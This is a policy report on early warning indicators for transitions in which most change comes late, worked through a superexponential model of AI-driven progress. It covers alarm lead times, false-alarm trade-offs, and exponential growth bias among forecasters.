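# Designing early warning indicators for transitions where most change comes last

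## Why a transition can look ordinary until near its end

An early warning indicator is a measurement people watch because it tends to change before an event they want time to prepare for. Health agencies watch clinic visits for signs of an epidemic, central banks watch lending for signs of a banking crisis, and economists watch orders for new goods for signs of a recession. A useful indicator changes early enough for people to act, without giving so many false alarms that they learn to ignore it.

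In a backloaded transition, growth feeds on itself strongly enough that most of the total change arrives in the last part of the period, so someone who looks at the figures halfway through may see little out of the ordinary. Artificial intelligence may produce such a transition. AI systems already do a growing share of the research that produces new AI systems, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this could set off an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They describe their evidence as preliminary. But if they are right, the statistics governments normally rely on could look unremarkable for much of the time available to prepare.

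### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 10 a year reaches 130 after three years and 200 after ten. Its percentage growth rate falls each year because 10 is a shrinking share of the total.

In this report, exponential growth means growth by the same percentage in every period. It can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" often just means fast. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows 10% a year reaches 133 after three years and 259 after ten. It doubles in a little over seven years, and would take the same time to double if it started at a million.

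In superexponential growth the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If a quantity starts at 100 and grows by 10% in the first year, 11% in the second, 12% in the third and so on, it reaches 386 after ten years. After three years, however, it is at 137, compared with 133 for exponential growth and 130 for linear growth. A measurement error of a few percent would be enough to hide the difference.

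Logistic growth begins almost exactly like exponential growth and then levels off at a ceiling, so its curve looks like a stretched S. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) derives it by subtracting from the exponential equation a term for some effect, such as overcrowding, that starts very small and eventually dominates. The percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the rate is only 1% below its original value, which nobody would notice, and at half the ceiling it has fallen by half.

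### The growth equation

A single equation covers the first three kinds:

dA/dt = cA^(1+e)

A is the size of whatever is growing, and t is time. dA/dt is the amount A gains per unit of time. The constant c sets the speed of growth. The exponent e is the strength of the feedback and determines the kind of growth.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate equals cA^e. If e is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If e is above zero, the growth rate rises as A rises. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^e, so the next doubling takes only 1/2^e as long. If e is below zero, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and the percentage growth rate falls towards zero even though A keeps rising. Linear growth is the case where e is −1. The logistic curve is not in this family because it needs an extra term for the ceiling.

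Chan and colleagues apply this equation to AI software. Their A is software quality, which is meant to combine how efficiently AI systems run and how much they can do, though they concede that nobody knows how to weigh the two against each other. They suppose that AI has taken over all AI research and that the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Better software then supplies proportionally more research labour from the same chips, and that labour improves the software further. But ideas tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which slows progress. The exponent e is 1.40, for how strongly progress responds to extra research labour, minus 1.01, for how quickly further ideas become harder to find, which gives e = 0.39. Both numbers are very uncertain averages of estimates from three subfields of AI research.

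With e at 0.39, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31 and takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software improvements cut the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability. The next doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. If e were −0.39 instead, the doublings would take 4.5, 5.9, 7.7 and 10.1 months, and no explosion would occur.

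### Nineteen months, step by step

Each doubling takes 0.763 times as long as the one before, so the durations add up to a finite total, T, even if the doublings never end. T is 4.5 / (1 − 0.763), or about 19.0 months. Taken literally, the equation implies infinitely many doublings before T and an infinite A at T.

The pace multiplier, written m, is the current rate of progress divided by a stated historical rate. Here the historical rate is the percentage growth rate at the start of the path. Solving the equation gives a simple rule: the pace reaches m times its starting value after

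T(1 − 1/m) months.

So the pace has doubled when half of T has passed, and it is ten times the starting pace when nine-tenths of T has passed. The ratio of A to its starting value is m^(1/e), or about m^2.56. The table is calculated from these two formulas. In its last column, 100% is the total rise in A from the start until the pace has increased tenfold.

| Pace multiplier | Months since start | Length of the next doubling, in months | A (start = 1) | Share of the rise completed |
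|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 1.3 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 9.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 12.7 | 1.5 | 17 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 15.2 | 0.9 | 62 | 17% |
| 10 | 17.1 | 0.45 | 367 | 100% |

Chan and colleagues note that at the tenfold pace, a year's worth of progress at today's speed would take about five weeks. They get their figure of roughly 17 months by adding up nine doublings, slightly more than the 8.5 that a tenfold pace requires. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) rework the sum and get 17.3 months for the nine doublings and 19.00 for T. They also point out that "a doubling time of 4.5 months" is ambiguous. If it describes the initial growth rate rather than the length of the first doubling, the first doubling takes 3.9 months and T falls to 16.65. This changes the dates by a couple of months but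 not the shape of the path.

At 9.5 months, 56% of the time to the tenfold pace has passed, but only 1.3% of the rise has happened. Linear growth between the same endpoints would have covered 56% of the rise by then, and exponential growth about 7%. On the superexponential path, 83% of the rise comes in the last eight weeks or so, from 15.2 to 17.1 months.

How backloaded this looks depends on the scale, though. Counted in doublings, the path is 30% complete at 9.5 months (2.6 doublings out of 8.5), which is behind schedule but still noticeable. The 1.3% figure is the right one to use if the consequences that worry a government grow in proportion to A. But if each doubling causes a similar amount of trouble, the transition is much less sudden than the last column of the table suggests, and a warning system has more early change to detect.

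### Where the equation stops applying

Nobody who uses this equation seems to expect A to become infinite. Chan and colleagues write that the equation breaks down in the limit because researchers must solve some problems one after another and hardware can run only so fast. They add that the feedback must weaken at some point as progress meets physical limits, though nobody knows how far off those limits are. Ord thinks the curve may still describe a large part of the climb well, even if it fails some time before T.

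Ord also raises a more specific objection about what Ord calls the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, from one AI system to the improved successor it helps to build. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real systems arrive in steps, and Ord proves that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. With a fixed generation time, growth can still be superexponential if each step brings a large enough gain. The objection has some force here because a doubling on the worked path takes less than three months from about the sixth month on, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more. Developers might get around this by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one, but how far that can go is unclear. If they cannot,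 improvement will come in steps, with long flat stretches in between during which a monitor detects no change.

Chance also affects the timing. Li and colleagues study a version of the model in which improvements arrive at random moments, more often as A grows. When each improvement doubles A, the path still takes 19 months on average, but it has a 5% chance of ending within about 9.7 months and a 5% chance of taking more than about 32. This spread would remain even if the parameters were known exactly. Li and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts of AI development, and the same applies to the table above. The table counts time from full automation of AI research, which has not happened, and assumes no shortage of computing power or data.

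There is also a historical reason for caution. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a superexponential curve to nearly two thousand years of world population estimates. The growth equation with e close to 1 describes their curve, which reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), population on that curve was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

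The date has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve gave fairly accurate totals through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. It failed because people chose to have fewer children, which the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs von Foerster had not allowed for. Many processes that start with exponential or faster growth bend into an S-curve in this way, and a good fit to the past, even a very long past, does not rule it out. Some models of world population date the end of its accelerating phase to the early 1970s, which means the growth rate turned about twenty years before the totals visibly departed from the curve.

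### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists have long sorted statistics by this kind of timing. The scheme goes back to lists that Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns compiled in the 1930s at the US National Bureau of Economic Research to track recessions and recoveries. The Conference Board, a business membership and research group, has maintained the American indexes since 1995.

Coincident indicators move together with the event of interest. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* lists employment, production, personal income, and manufacturing and trade sales. These measure economic activity itself, so they define when a recession is under way. Leading indicators, such as new orders, housing permits, stock prices and average weekly hours, move before the event. Lagging indicators, such as the average duration of unemployment, move after it. They are still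 useful because several of them track the costs of doing business, and a faster rise in these costs late in an expansion can be a sign of growing imbalances.

An indicator is leading, coincident or lagging only in relation to a stated event. The Conference Board's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?* (2022) describes the coincident index as the target that the leading index is meant to forecast, so an economist has to choose the coincident measure before calling anything else "leading".

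A backloaded transition differs from a business cycle in that the level of activity never turns. In a recession, output stops rising and starts to fall, so analysts can date the peak. On the worked path, A is still rising in the seventeenth month, as it was in the first, and only its growth rate has changed. The pace multiplier is therefore the coincident measure of the transition, and the level of A behaves more like a lagging indicator. A leading indicator would have to move before the pace does. For AI, an obvious candidate is the share of research work that AI systems carry out.

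Most of the figures that reach policymakers are levels, or are read as levels. Suppose an analyst sees A double in the first 4.5 months and assumes it will keep doubling at that interval. At 9.5 months the forecast is 4.3 and the true value is 5.9, a gap the analyst could attribute to a good half-year or measurement error. At 17.1 months the forecast is 14 and the true value is 367. The growth rate gives a much earlier sign. A rises by 55% over the first three months and by 102% over the three months ending at 9.5. By then the instantaneous growth rate has doubled, with almost 99% of the rise in A still to come. But a growth rate is calculated from two measured levels and includes the errors in both, so it is noisier than the levels themselves.

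## Deciding what to warn of and how early

A warning can be right or wrong only if observers can later agree whether the event took place. There is no agreed definition of an intelligence explosion yet. Chan and colleagues call a precise working definition "tricky" and leave it to future work. Anyone designing an indicator therefore has to choose a definition, and all the obvious candidates have serious flaws.

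### Defining the event and its onset

Economists who study financial crises have faced a similar problem. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, point out that "banking crisis" could mean the failure of a single bank, emergency lending by the central bank or a government guarantee. They chose to predict costly asset price booms instead. A boom is at least three consecutive quarters in which an inflation-adjusted index of share and property prices stands more than 1.75 standard deviations above its trend. It is costly if the economy then grows at least three percentage points less than its potential over the next three years. Anyone with the data can apply this definition and get the same answer, but only after those three years. Alessi and Detken could not classify 15 of their 60 booms because the later data did not yet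 exist.

The closest equivalent for AI is a pace multiplier of 2, meaning that the transition begins when AI progress reaches twice its historical rate. This happens at 9.5 months on the worked path, but in practice the date depends on how observers measure progress and which years they use as the baseline. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes human experts. Chan and colleagues report that the time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. The pace multiplier is therefore already about 2.3 if the baseline is the earlier trend, but only 1 if it is the recent trend. Unless observers agree in advance on the measure, the baseline and a minimum duration, they could argue indefinitely about when the transition began.

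A doubled pace also doesn't show that a feedback loop caused it, since developers might achieve it just by buying far more chips. Chan and colleagues cite a stricter notion, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems would be enough to speed up progress even if human labour and computing power stopped growing. This notion is closer to what matters, but nobody can observe such acceleration directly while spending on chips is still rising.

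Economic definitions are convenient because statistical agencies already publish the figures. One option is a threshold, such as world output growing by 9% a year, roughly three times its usual rate. Another is whether world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year, a test some AI forecasters use to distinguish gradual transitions from abrupt ones. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. This test is close to useless for defining onset, because nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until it is complete.

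Output is also likely to change late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, separates the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide use and from its measurable effects on society. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will be as slow, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But even a one-year lag would use up most of the time on the worked path.

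Some forecasters would rather warn of a point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This is arguably what a government should care about most, and it could come before any economic acceleration. European powers controlled much of the Americas and the main sea routes by 1700, well before growth in world output picked up. Other forecasters expect output to accelerate first, because companies can adopt new AI systems so quickly. Because nobody can measure a point of no return, and people might dispute for years whether they had passed one, it makes more sense as a deadline for the response than as a trigger for the warning.

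The most workable approach seems to be to define both an observable onset, such as a doubled pace on a named measure, and a later event that the response has to precede. The calculations below use a tenfold pace as the later event, but different responses may need different pairs. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should follow capabilities, because a system that can help someone design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. They argue that policies on jobs and retraining can mostly follow observed economic effects, though governments would still have to build the machinery for them years ahead.

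### Working back from the response

The required lead time is the time it takes to measure a change, report it, decide what to do and act. In *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, Drehmann and Juselius (2012) work out this lead time for rules that make banks hold more capital as a cushion against losses. Banks get a year to comply, data arrive late, and policymakers usually watch a trend for some time before they change course. Drehmann and Juselius therefore conclude that the warning should come at least one and a half to two years before a crisis. Coudert and Idier (2017) want one to three years, and caution that raising capital requirements just before a crisis would make matters worse for the banks.

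A warning can also come too early. Drehmann and Juselius set the limit at about five years ahead, because booms are popular and critics of an early measure can always say that this time is different.

The worked path allows far less time than any of this. An alarm raised when the pace doubles leaves 7.6 months before the pace reaches ten times its starting rate. The table subtracts delays from those 7.6 months one by one. The first delay follows from the path itself. Growth measured over the past three months reaches double its starting rate 1.4 months late, because the window still includes slower months. The other delays are guesses, and they are not especially pessimistic.

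| Step | Delay, in months | Months left before tenfold pace | True pace multiplier by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace doubles | – | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Analysts measure growth over three months | 1.4 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Companies compile and report the figures | 1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Officials wait a quarter for confirmation | 3 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Officials decide | 1 | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| The response takes effect | 3 | −1.8 | over 10 |

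Time runs out 1.2 months into the response. Waiting for confirmation takes as long as the response itself, but officials may be reluctant to skip it, since a signal that switches on and off is a poor basis for policy. Monthly reporting would cut this wait from three months to one, and the response would then take effect with less than a week to spare. The confirmation would also be weaker, because two three-month windows that start a month apart share most of their data. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. On the worked path, one annual report could show the pace at 1.37 times its starting value and the next at 10 times.

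Officials could also set the alarm to go off earlier. If the whole process takes R months and T is the 19-month total, the alarm has to come when the pace multiplier is

1 / (0.1 + R/T).

The delays in the table add up to 9.4 months, so the alarm must come when the pace reaches about 1.7. If the response took a year, as it does for banks, the total would be 18.4 months. That is longer than the path to the tenfold pace, so no measure of pace could give enough warning. A government would have to rely on an indicator that changes before the path begins, or complete most of the response in advance. Chan and colleagues favour advance preparation partly because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish.

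An earlier alarm has a cost, however. It relies on a smaller change in the data, so it will more often be wrong.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is an alarm followed by the event within the stated period. A miss is an event without an alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm without the event. When events are rare, there is usually neither an alarm nor an event, so overall accuracy is misleading. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts for parts of the United States, and about 96% of them were right. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR recounts in *Finley Tornados* that a critic pointed out anyone could reach 98.2% by always forecasting "no tornado". Of Finley's 100 forecasts of a tornado, 72 were false alarms.

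Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if the base rate, the share of occasions on which the event occurs, is low enough. Times Higher Education reports an example from the researcher Robert Matthews. British weather forecasts were 83% accurate, but rain fell in only about one hour in 12. Suppose the 83% applies to wet and dry hours alike. In 1,200 hours, the forecasts correctly predict rain in 83 of the 100 wet ones and wrongly predict it in 187 of the 1,100 dry ones. A forecast of rain is then more than twice as likely to be wrong as right.

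The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose officials check an indicator 1,000 times, and a transition follows 50 of those checks within the stated period. This 5% base rate is an assumption, since nobody knows the real one. An indicator that caught 90% of the transitions and gave a false alarm on 10% of the other checks would produce 45 hits and 95 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

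Real indicators are often worse than that, and officials have to choose where to set the threshold. In the table below, an indicator with a low threshold catches 90% of transitions but also goes off on 30% of the other occasions, while one with a high threshold catches 60% and goes off on 4%. Each response costs 1 unit and is assumed to prevent the whole loss. The last two columns give the total cost when an unprevented transition costs 5 units and when it costs 100.

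| Policy | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, loss of 5 | Total cost, loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 50 | 0 | 250 | 5,000 |
| High threshold | 30 | 20 | 38 | 168 | 2,068 |
| Low threshold | 45 | 5 | 285 | 355 | 830 |
| Always act | 50 | 0 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With a loss of 5, the high threshold gives the lowest total loss, and the low threshold is worse than having no indicator. With a loss of 100, the low threshold gives the lowest total loss, even though 86% of its alarms are false.

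### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters use a simple rule for such choices, which is that a response costing C that avoids a loss of L is worthwhile whenever the probability of the event exceeds C/L. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each give up an hour's work at $10 lose $60, and a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs the village $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of the alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

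L is only the part of the loss that the response can prevent. Drehmann and Juselius therefore multiply the cost of a crisis by the effectiveness of the measure. If two measures cost the same, one that prevents half the damage needs twice the crisis probability to justify it as one that prevents all of it.

If the loss is large enough, the rule makes the indicator unnecessary. With a loss of 1,000 in the example above, C/L is 0.1%, far below the 5% base rate, so always acting is the cheapest of the four policies. Drehmann and Juselius note that for banks, intervening in every period is equivalent to setting a permanent minimum standard. An argument that a transition would be catastrophic therefore supports permanent safeguards at least as much as better indicators.

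### The policymaker's loss function

Alessi and Detken express the same trade-off in terms of error rates:

loss = θ × (share of events missed) + (1 − θ) × (share of quiet periods with a false alarm)

The weight θ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a policymaker who minds misses more. A policymaker who never acts misses every event and has a loss of θ, while one who always acts has a loss of 1 − θ. Alessi and Detken measure an indicator's usefulness by how far its loss falls below the smaller of these two.

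In the example above, the low threshold misses 10% of events and gives false alarms in 30% of quiet periods, while the high threshold misses 40% and gives false alarms in 4%. If θ is 0.5, their losses are 0.20 and 0.22, so they perform about equally well. If θ is 0.3, the losses are 0.24 and 0.15, and the high threshold is clearly better. If θ is 0.8, the losses are 0.14 and 0.33. Always acting would give a loss of 0.20, so only the low threshold improves on it.

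It is easy to choose θ badly, because error rates conceal how rare the event is. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, show how to correct for this. Let μ be the weight on one missed event, 1 − μ the weight on one false alarm, and P the base rate. Then

θ = μP / (μP + (1 − μ)(1 − P)).

A policymaker who considers one miss four times as bad as one false alarm has a μ of 0.8. At a base rate of 5%, the correct θ is 0.17 rather than 0.8, which changes the choice from the low threshold to the high one. This matches the column with a loss of 5, where the loss from a miss is 4 units more than that from a timely response.

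Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, objected to Sarlin's earlier proposal to build in the base rate. They argued that the results shift too much with small changes in preferences, and that policymakers would find the method hard to use. For AI, P is also a guess. Sarlin and von Schweinitz also recommend a simpler method, fixing a probability threshold beforehand from preferences alone (20% for the policymaker just described). They found that thresholds tuned to past crises partly fit noise and on average do worse on new data. Designers of AI indicators have little choice but to follow this advice, because there are no past intelligence explosions to tune on.

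### Acting early without losing trust

Alessi and Detken believe that most central bankers have a θ below 0.5, meaning they mind false alarms more than missed crises. A central bank that misses a bubble can still cut interest rates and lend freely afterwards, but one that acts on a false alarm faces public anger for cutting a boom short. Even a correct alarm may attract blame, since nobody can see the crisis that the response prevented. AI officials would face the same incentives, perhaps with less chance to repair a miss. Chan and colleagues warn that the chance to act may be lost once an intelligence explosion begins.

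Sarma and colleagues set out the arguments for and against acting early. If AI advances quickly and governments are unprepared, developers could release dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it advances slowly, evaluation teams and monitoring systems built too early will still be useful. But premature regulation can favour large incumbents and discourage research, and nobody will be able to count the research that was never done. People can also justify almost any amount of precaution by appealing to catastrophic risk. Sarma and colleagues recommend actions worth taking however quickly AI advances.

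The cost-loss rule suggests giving each response its own threshold. If monthly reporting costs a hundredth of the loss it would help avoid, officials should require it once the probability passes 1%. If suspending large training runs costs a fifth of the loss it would avoid, they should wait until the probability passes 20%. Reversible measures deserve lower thresholds because officials can end them after a false alarm, which limits the cost to a few months. This holds only if officials do end them, and temporary measures sometimes outlast the reasons for them. CAWCR accepts a similar argument for fog at airports, where a missed forecast causes such large losses that deliberately forecasting too much fog can be justified.

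The main objection is that false alarms make people stop listening. If the errors were independent, even the high threshold in the example, with a 4% false-alarm rate, would have a 77% chance of at least one false alarm in three years of monthly checks. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, acknowledges in *What do EWIs tell us?* that its own crisis indicators often crossed their thresholds when no crisis followed within three years.

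The evidence is mixed on how much false alarms weaken the response to later warnings. *Crying Wolf*, from an Australian bushfire research centre, argues that people take "warning fatigue" for granted. According to Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a single false alarm usually does not reduce the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened, but warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* notes that earlier researchers had found little evidence of such an effect, but its own comparison across the United States found more deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common. These sources all concern the public's response to natural hazards, and ministers with their own analysts may react differently.

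Roulston and Smith calculated the best warning threshold for a forecaster if false alarms erode trust. In their simplest model, the share of people who respond equals the threshold, so a warning issued at 30% probability gets a response from 30% of people. When acting costs very little, the best threshold is then about 58% instead of nearly zero, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. For rare events and users who are very intolerant of false alarms, however, raising the threshold cuts expected costs by less than 5%, because forecasters are hardly ever confident enough to reach it. This may well be true of an AI transition.

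Roulston and Smith prefer forecasters to publish the probability and leave the decision to the people who bear the consequences. Officials can also protect trust by keeping their first responses quiet. Asking companies for monthly data, for example, requires no public warning, so officials lose little credibility if the signal fades.

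## Why forecasters expect straight lines

Even a good indicator fails if its readers misjudge what the latest figure implies for the coming months, and they usually do when growth compounds. Psychologists have documented exponential growth bias since the 1970s. This is the tendency to underestimate compounding growth, often by extending a curve as a straight line.

### How large the bias is

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports an experiment with 459 Swiss university students from outside science, engineering and mathematics. It took place in late March 2020, when COVID-19 had closed Switzerland's universities and most of its shops. Some of the students were told that a country had 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26% a day, and were asked how many people would be infected after 30 days. The correct answer is about a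 million. Their median answer was 15,000, and 90% guessed too low. Straight-line growth, adding 26% of the original 974 each day, would give about 8,600.

Several researchers have tried to capture such answers in a formula, and Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, set the formulas side by side. If a quantity starts at A₀ and grows at a rate r, its true value after t periods is A₀(1 + r)^t. Wagenaar and Sagaria proposed in 1975 that people instead perceive

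αA₀(1 + r)^(βt),

where α is at least 1 and β lies between 0 and 1. Stango and Zinman (2009) used the special case in which α is 1, so that people in effect shorten the time over which growth compounds. Levy and Tasoff (2016) proposed a weighted average of the true curve and a straight line:

wA₀(1 + r)^t + (1 − w)A₀(1 + rt).

The median answer of 15,000 corresponds to a β of 0.39, as if the students had projected growth over 12 days instead of 30, or to a w of less than 0.01, which is almost a pure straight line. The students also answered a version in which cases grow by 9% a day. The correct answer to that version is about 13,000, but the median answer was 5,000, which gives a β of 0.63 and a w of 0.15. These values are rough because they come only from medians, but both parameters are lower, meaning a stronger bias, when growth is faster. An agency therefore can't correct its readers'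 guesses by a fixed factor, and the guesses will probably get worse as a transition speeds up.

For *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation*, Banerjee and Majumdar (2020) recruited 700 people in India through an online marketplace and showed them case counts from the United States without naming the country: 338 on day 0, 1,312 on day 5 and 4,661 on day 10. Participants who predicted day 35 directly gave an average of about 33,000. The true figure was about 557,000, so they missed 94% of the rise. People who saw a similar series as plain numbers made much the same predictions, so hope that the disease would fade does not seem to explain the error.

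The bias affects decisions too. People with a stronger bias put more of a small stake into a risky investment and were more optimistic about the economy. Banerjee and Majumdar also cite findings that biased households save less and borrow more (Stango and Zinman) and accumulate fewer assets (Levy and Tasoff).

### What reduces it

Schonger and Sele also asked the students about the benefit of a policy of handwashing, distancing and similar measures that would cut daily growth from 26% to 9%, or equivalently lengthen the doubling time from three days to eight. They randomly assigned each student one of four versions of the question.

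| Growth stated as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rate | Cases avoided in 30 days | 986,000 | 8,600 | 94% |
| Doubling time | Cases avoided in 30 days | 984,000 | 82,000 | 87% |
| Daily rate | Days gained before 1 million cases | 50 | 60 | 44% |
| Doubling time | Days gained before 1 million cases | 50 | 50 | 36% |

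Asking about time instead of cases made by far the largest difference. Doubling times helped less with this question, and the difference between 94% and 87% could be due to chance. They helped more with the simpler question of how many cases there would be without any measures, where they raised the median answer from 15,000 to 256,000. The choice of numbers may have made this format look slightly more helpful than it is, because a three-day doubling time gives exactly ten doublings in 30 days, and many people know that ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand.

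Knowing about the bias did not protect the students from it. At least 83% of those who gave their estimates as numbers of cases believed that most other participants had guessed too low, and most of them guessed too low themselves. Schonger and Sele conclude that teaching people about the bias is not enough.

Banerjee and Majumdar tested three other remedies. When participants predicted days 15, 20, 25 and 30 before day 35, their average prediction for day 35 increased to about 119,000, which still missed 77% of the rise. When they also learned the true figure after each prediction, the average increased to about 500,000, and the remaining error was not statistically significant. A third group saw a range from a statistical model before each prediction and averaged 480,000.

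The last two results are weaker than they look. Participants who received feedback already knew the day-30 figure when they predicted day 35, so they were predicting only five days ahead. The model's ranges came from an exponential curve that Banerjee and Majumdar fitted to the actual data, apparently including days that a real forecaster would not yet have seen. Both groups still guessed significantly too low on average across all five predictions. Feedback probably does help, but forecasters cannot get feedback on a distant future before it happens.

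In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) found that people underestimated the spread of COVID-19 less when they saw past cases as raw numbers instead of a graph. But in the later experiment, feedback worked equally well as numbers or as a graph.

### Presenting a growing quantity

These experiments suggest that an agency should publish several consecutive doubling times. On the worked path, a report that the last three doublings took 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months shows the acceleration, while the levels 1, 2, 4 and 8 look like ordinary exponential growth. Where a source gives only a percentage growth rate, dividing 72 by it gives the approximate doubling time, so growth of 9% a month means a doubling in about eight months.

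Forecasters should state when a quantity will reach a threshold, and people proposing a measure should state how much time it would gain. On the worked path, if a policy halved the speed of software progress from the moment the pace doubled, the software level otherwise due in month 17.1 would arrive 7.6 months later. Officials can compare that delay with the time they need to respond.

Forecasts of dates are also less sensitive to errors in the doubling time. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to epidemic growth, gives the example of an Olympic swimming pool that starts with one drop of water. If the amount doubles every ten seconds, the pool overflows after six minutes, though it is only about 1.5% full after five. Suppose doubling takes 11 seconds instead. The pool is then about a tenth full after six minutes, so a forecast of the level is wrong by a factor of ten, but a forecast of when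 the pool overflows is wrong by only 36 seconds. On the worked path, if the first doubling takes 10% longer than expected, A stands at about 79 in month 17.1 instead of 367, but every date comes just 10% later.

An agency can provide feedback by publishing a forecast for the next quarter with each release, alongside the error in its previous forecast. It should also publish its own range for the longer term instead of leaving readers to extend the series by eye.

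Schonger and Sele asked their students not to use calculators, whereas officials have analysts and spreadsheets. A spreadsheet removes the arithmetic error, but someone still has to choose which curve to extend. In the worked example, even an analyst who compounds the first doubling correctly forecasts a level far below the true one.

### Whether experts do better

Education seems to be of only limited help against this bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a review of this research, cites studies that found the bias even among people with advanced training in mathematics. Better evidence on expert judgment comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people state probabilities and organisers later score those probabilities.

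In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the institute has scored 38 of the 172 questions. Four were about AI. Three of these concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and the fourth concerned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On these four questions, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI system winning gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

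Four questions are a small sample, and rapid progress in language models affected all of them. The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The result supports using trend extrapolation as a baseline, though it would miss an acceleration.

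*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

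When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling every seven months. That rate matches the older trend and is much slower than the trend since 2024. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of a new model from the AI company Anthropic. The increase from 1.5 hours was already 84% of what the median expert expected by the end of the year.

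The same experts gave even odds that the time horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If it kept gaining as many hours per month as they expected for the rest of 2026, it would pass eight hours in about September 2028, so their longer forecast was slower than a straight line through their shorter one. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was close to a straight line. Medians from separate questions need not form one consistent view, and some panellists may have doubted that METR's test could still measure such long tasks. But these answers show little sign that either group expected exponential growth, let alone growth faster than exponential.

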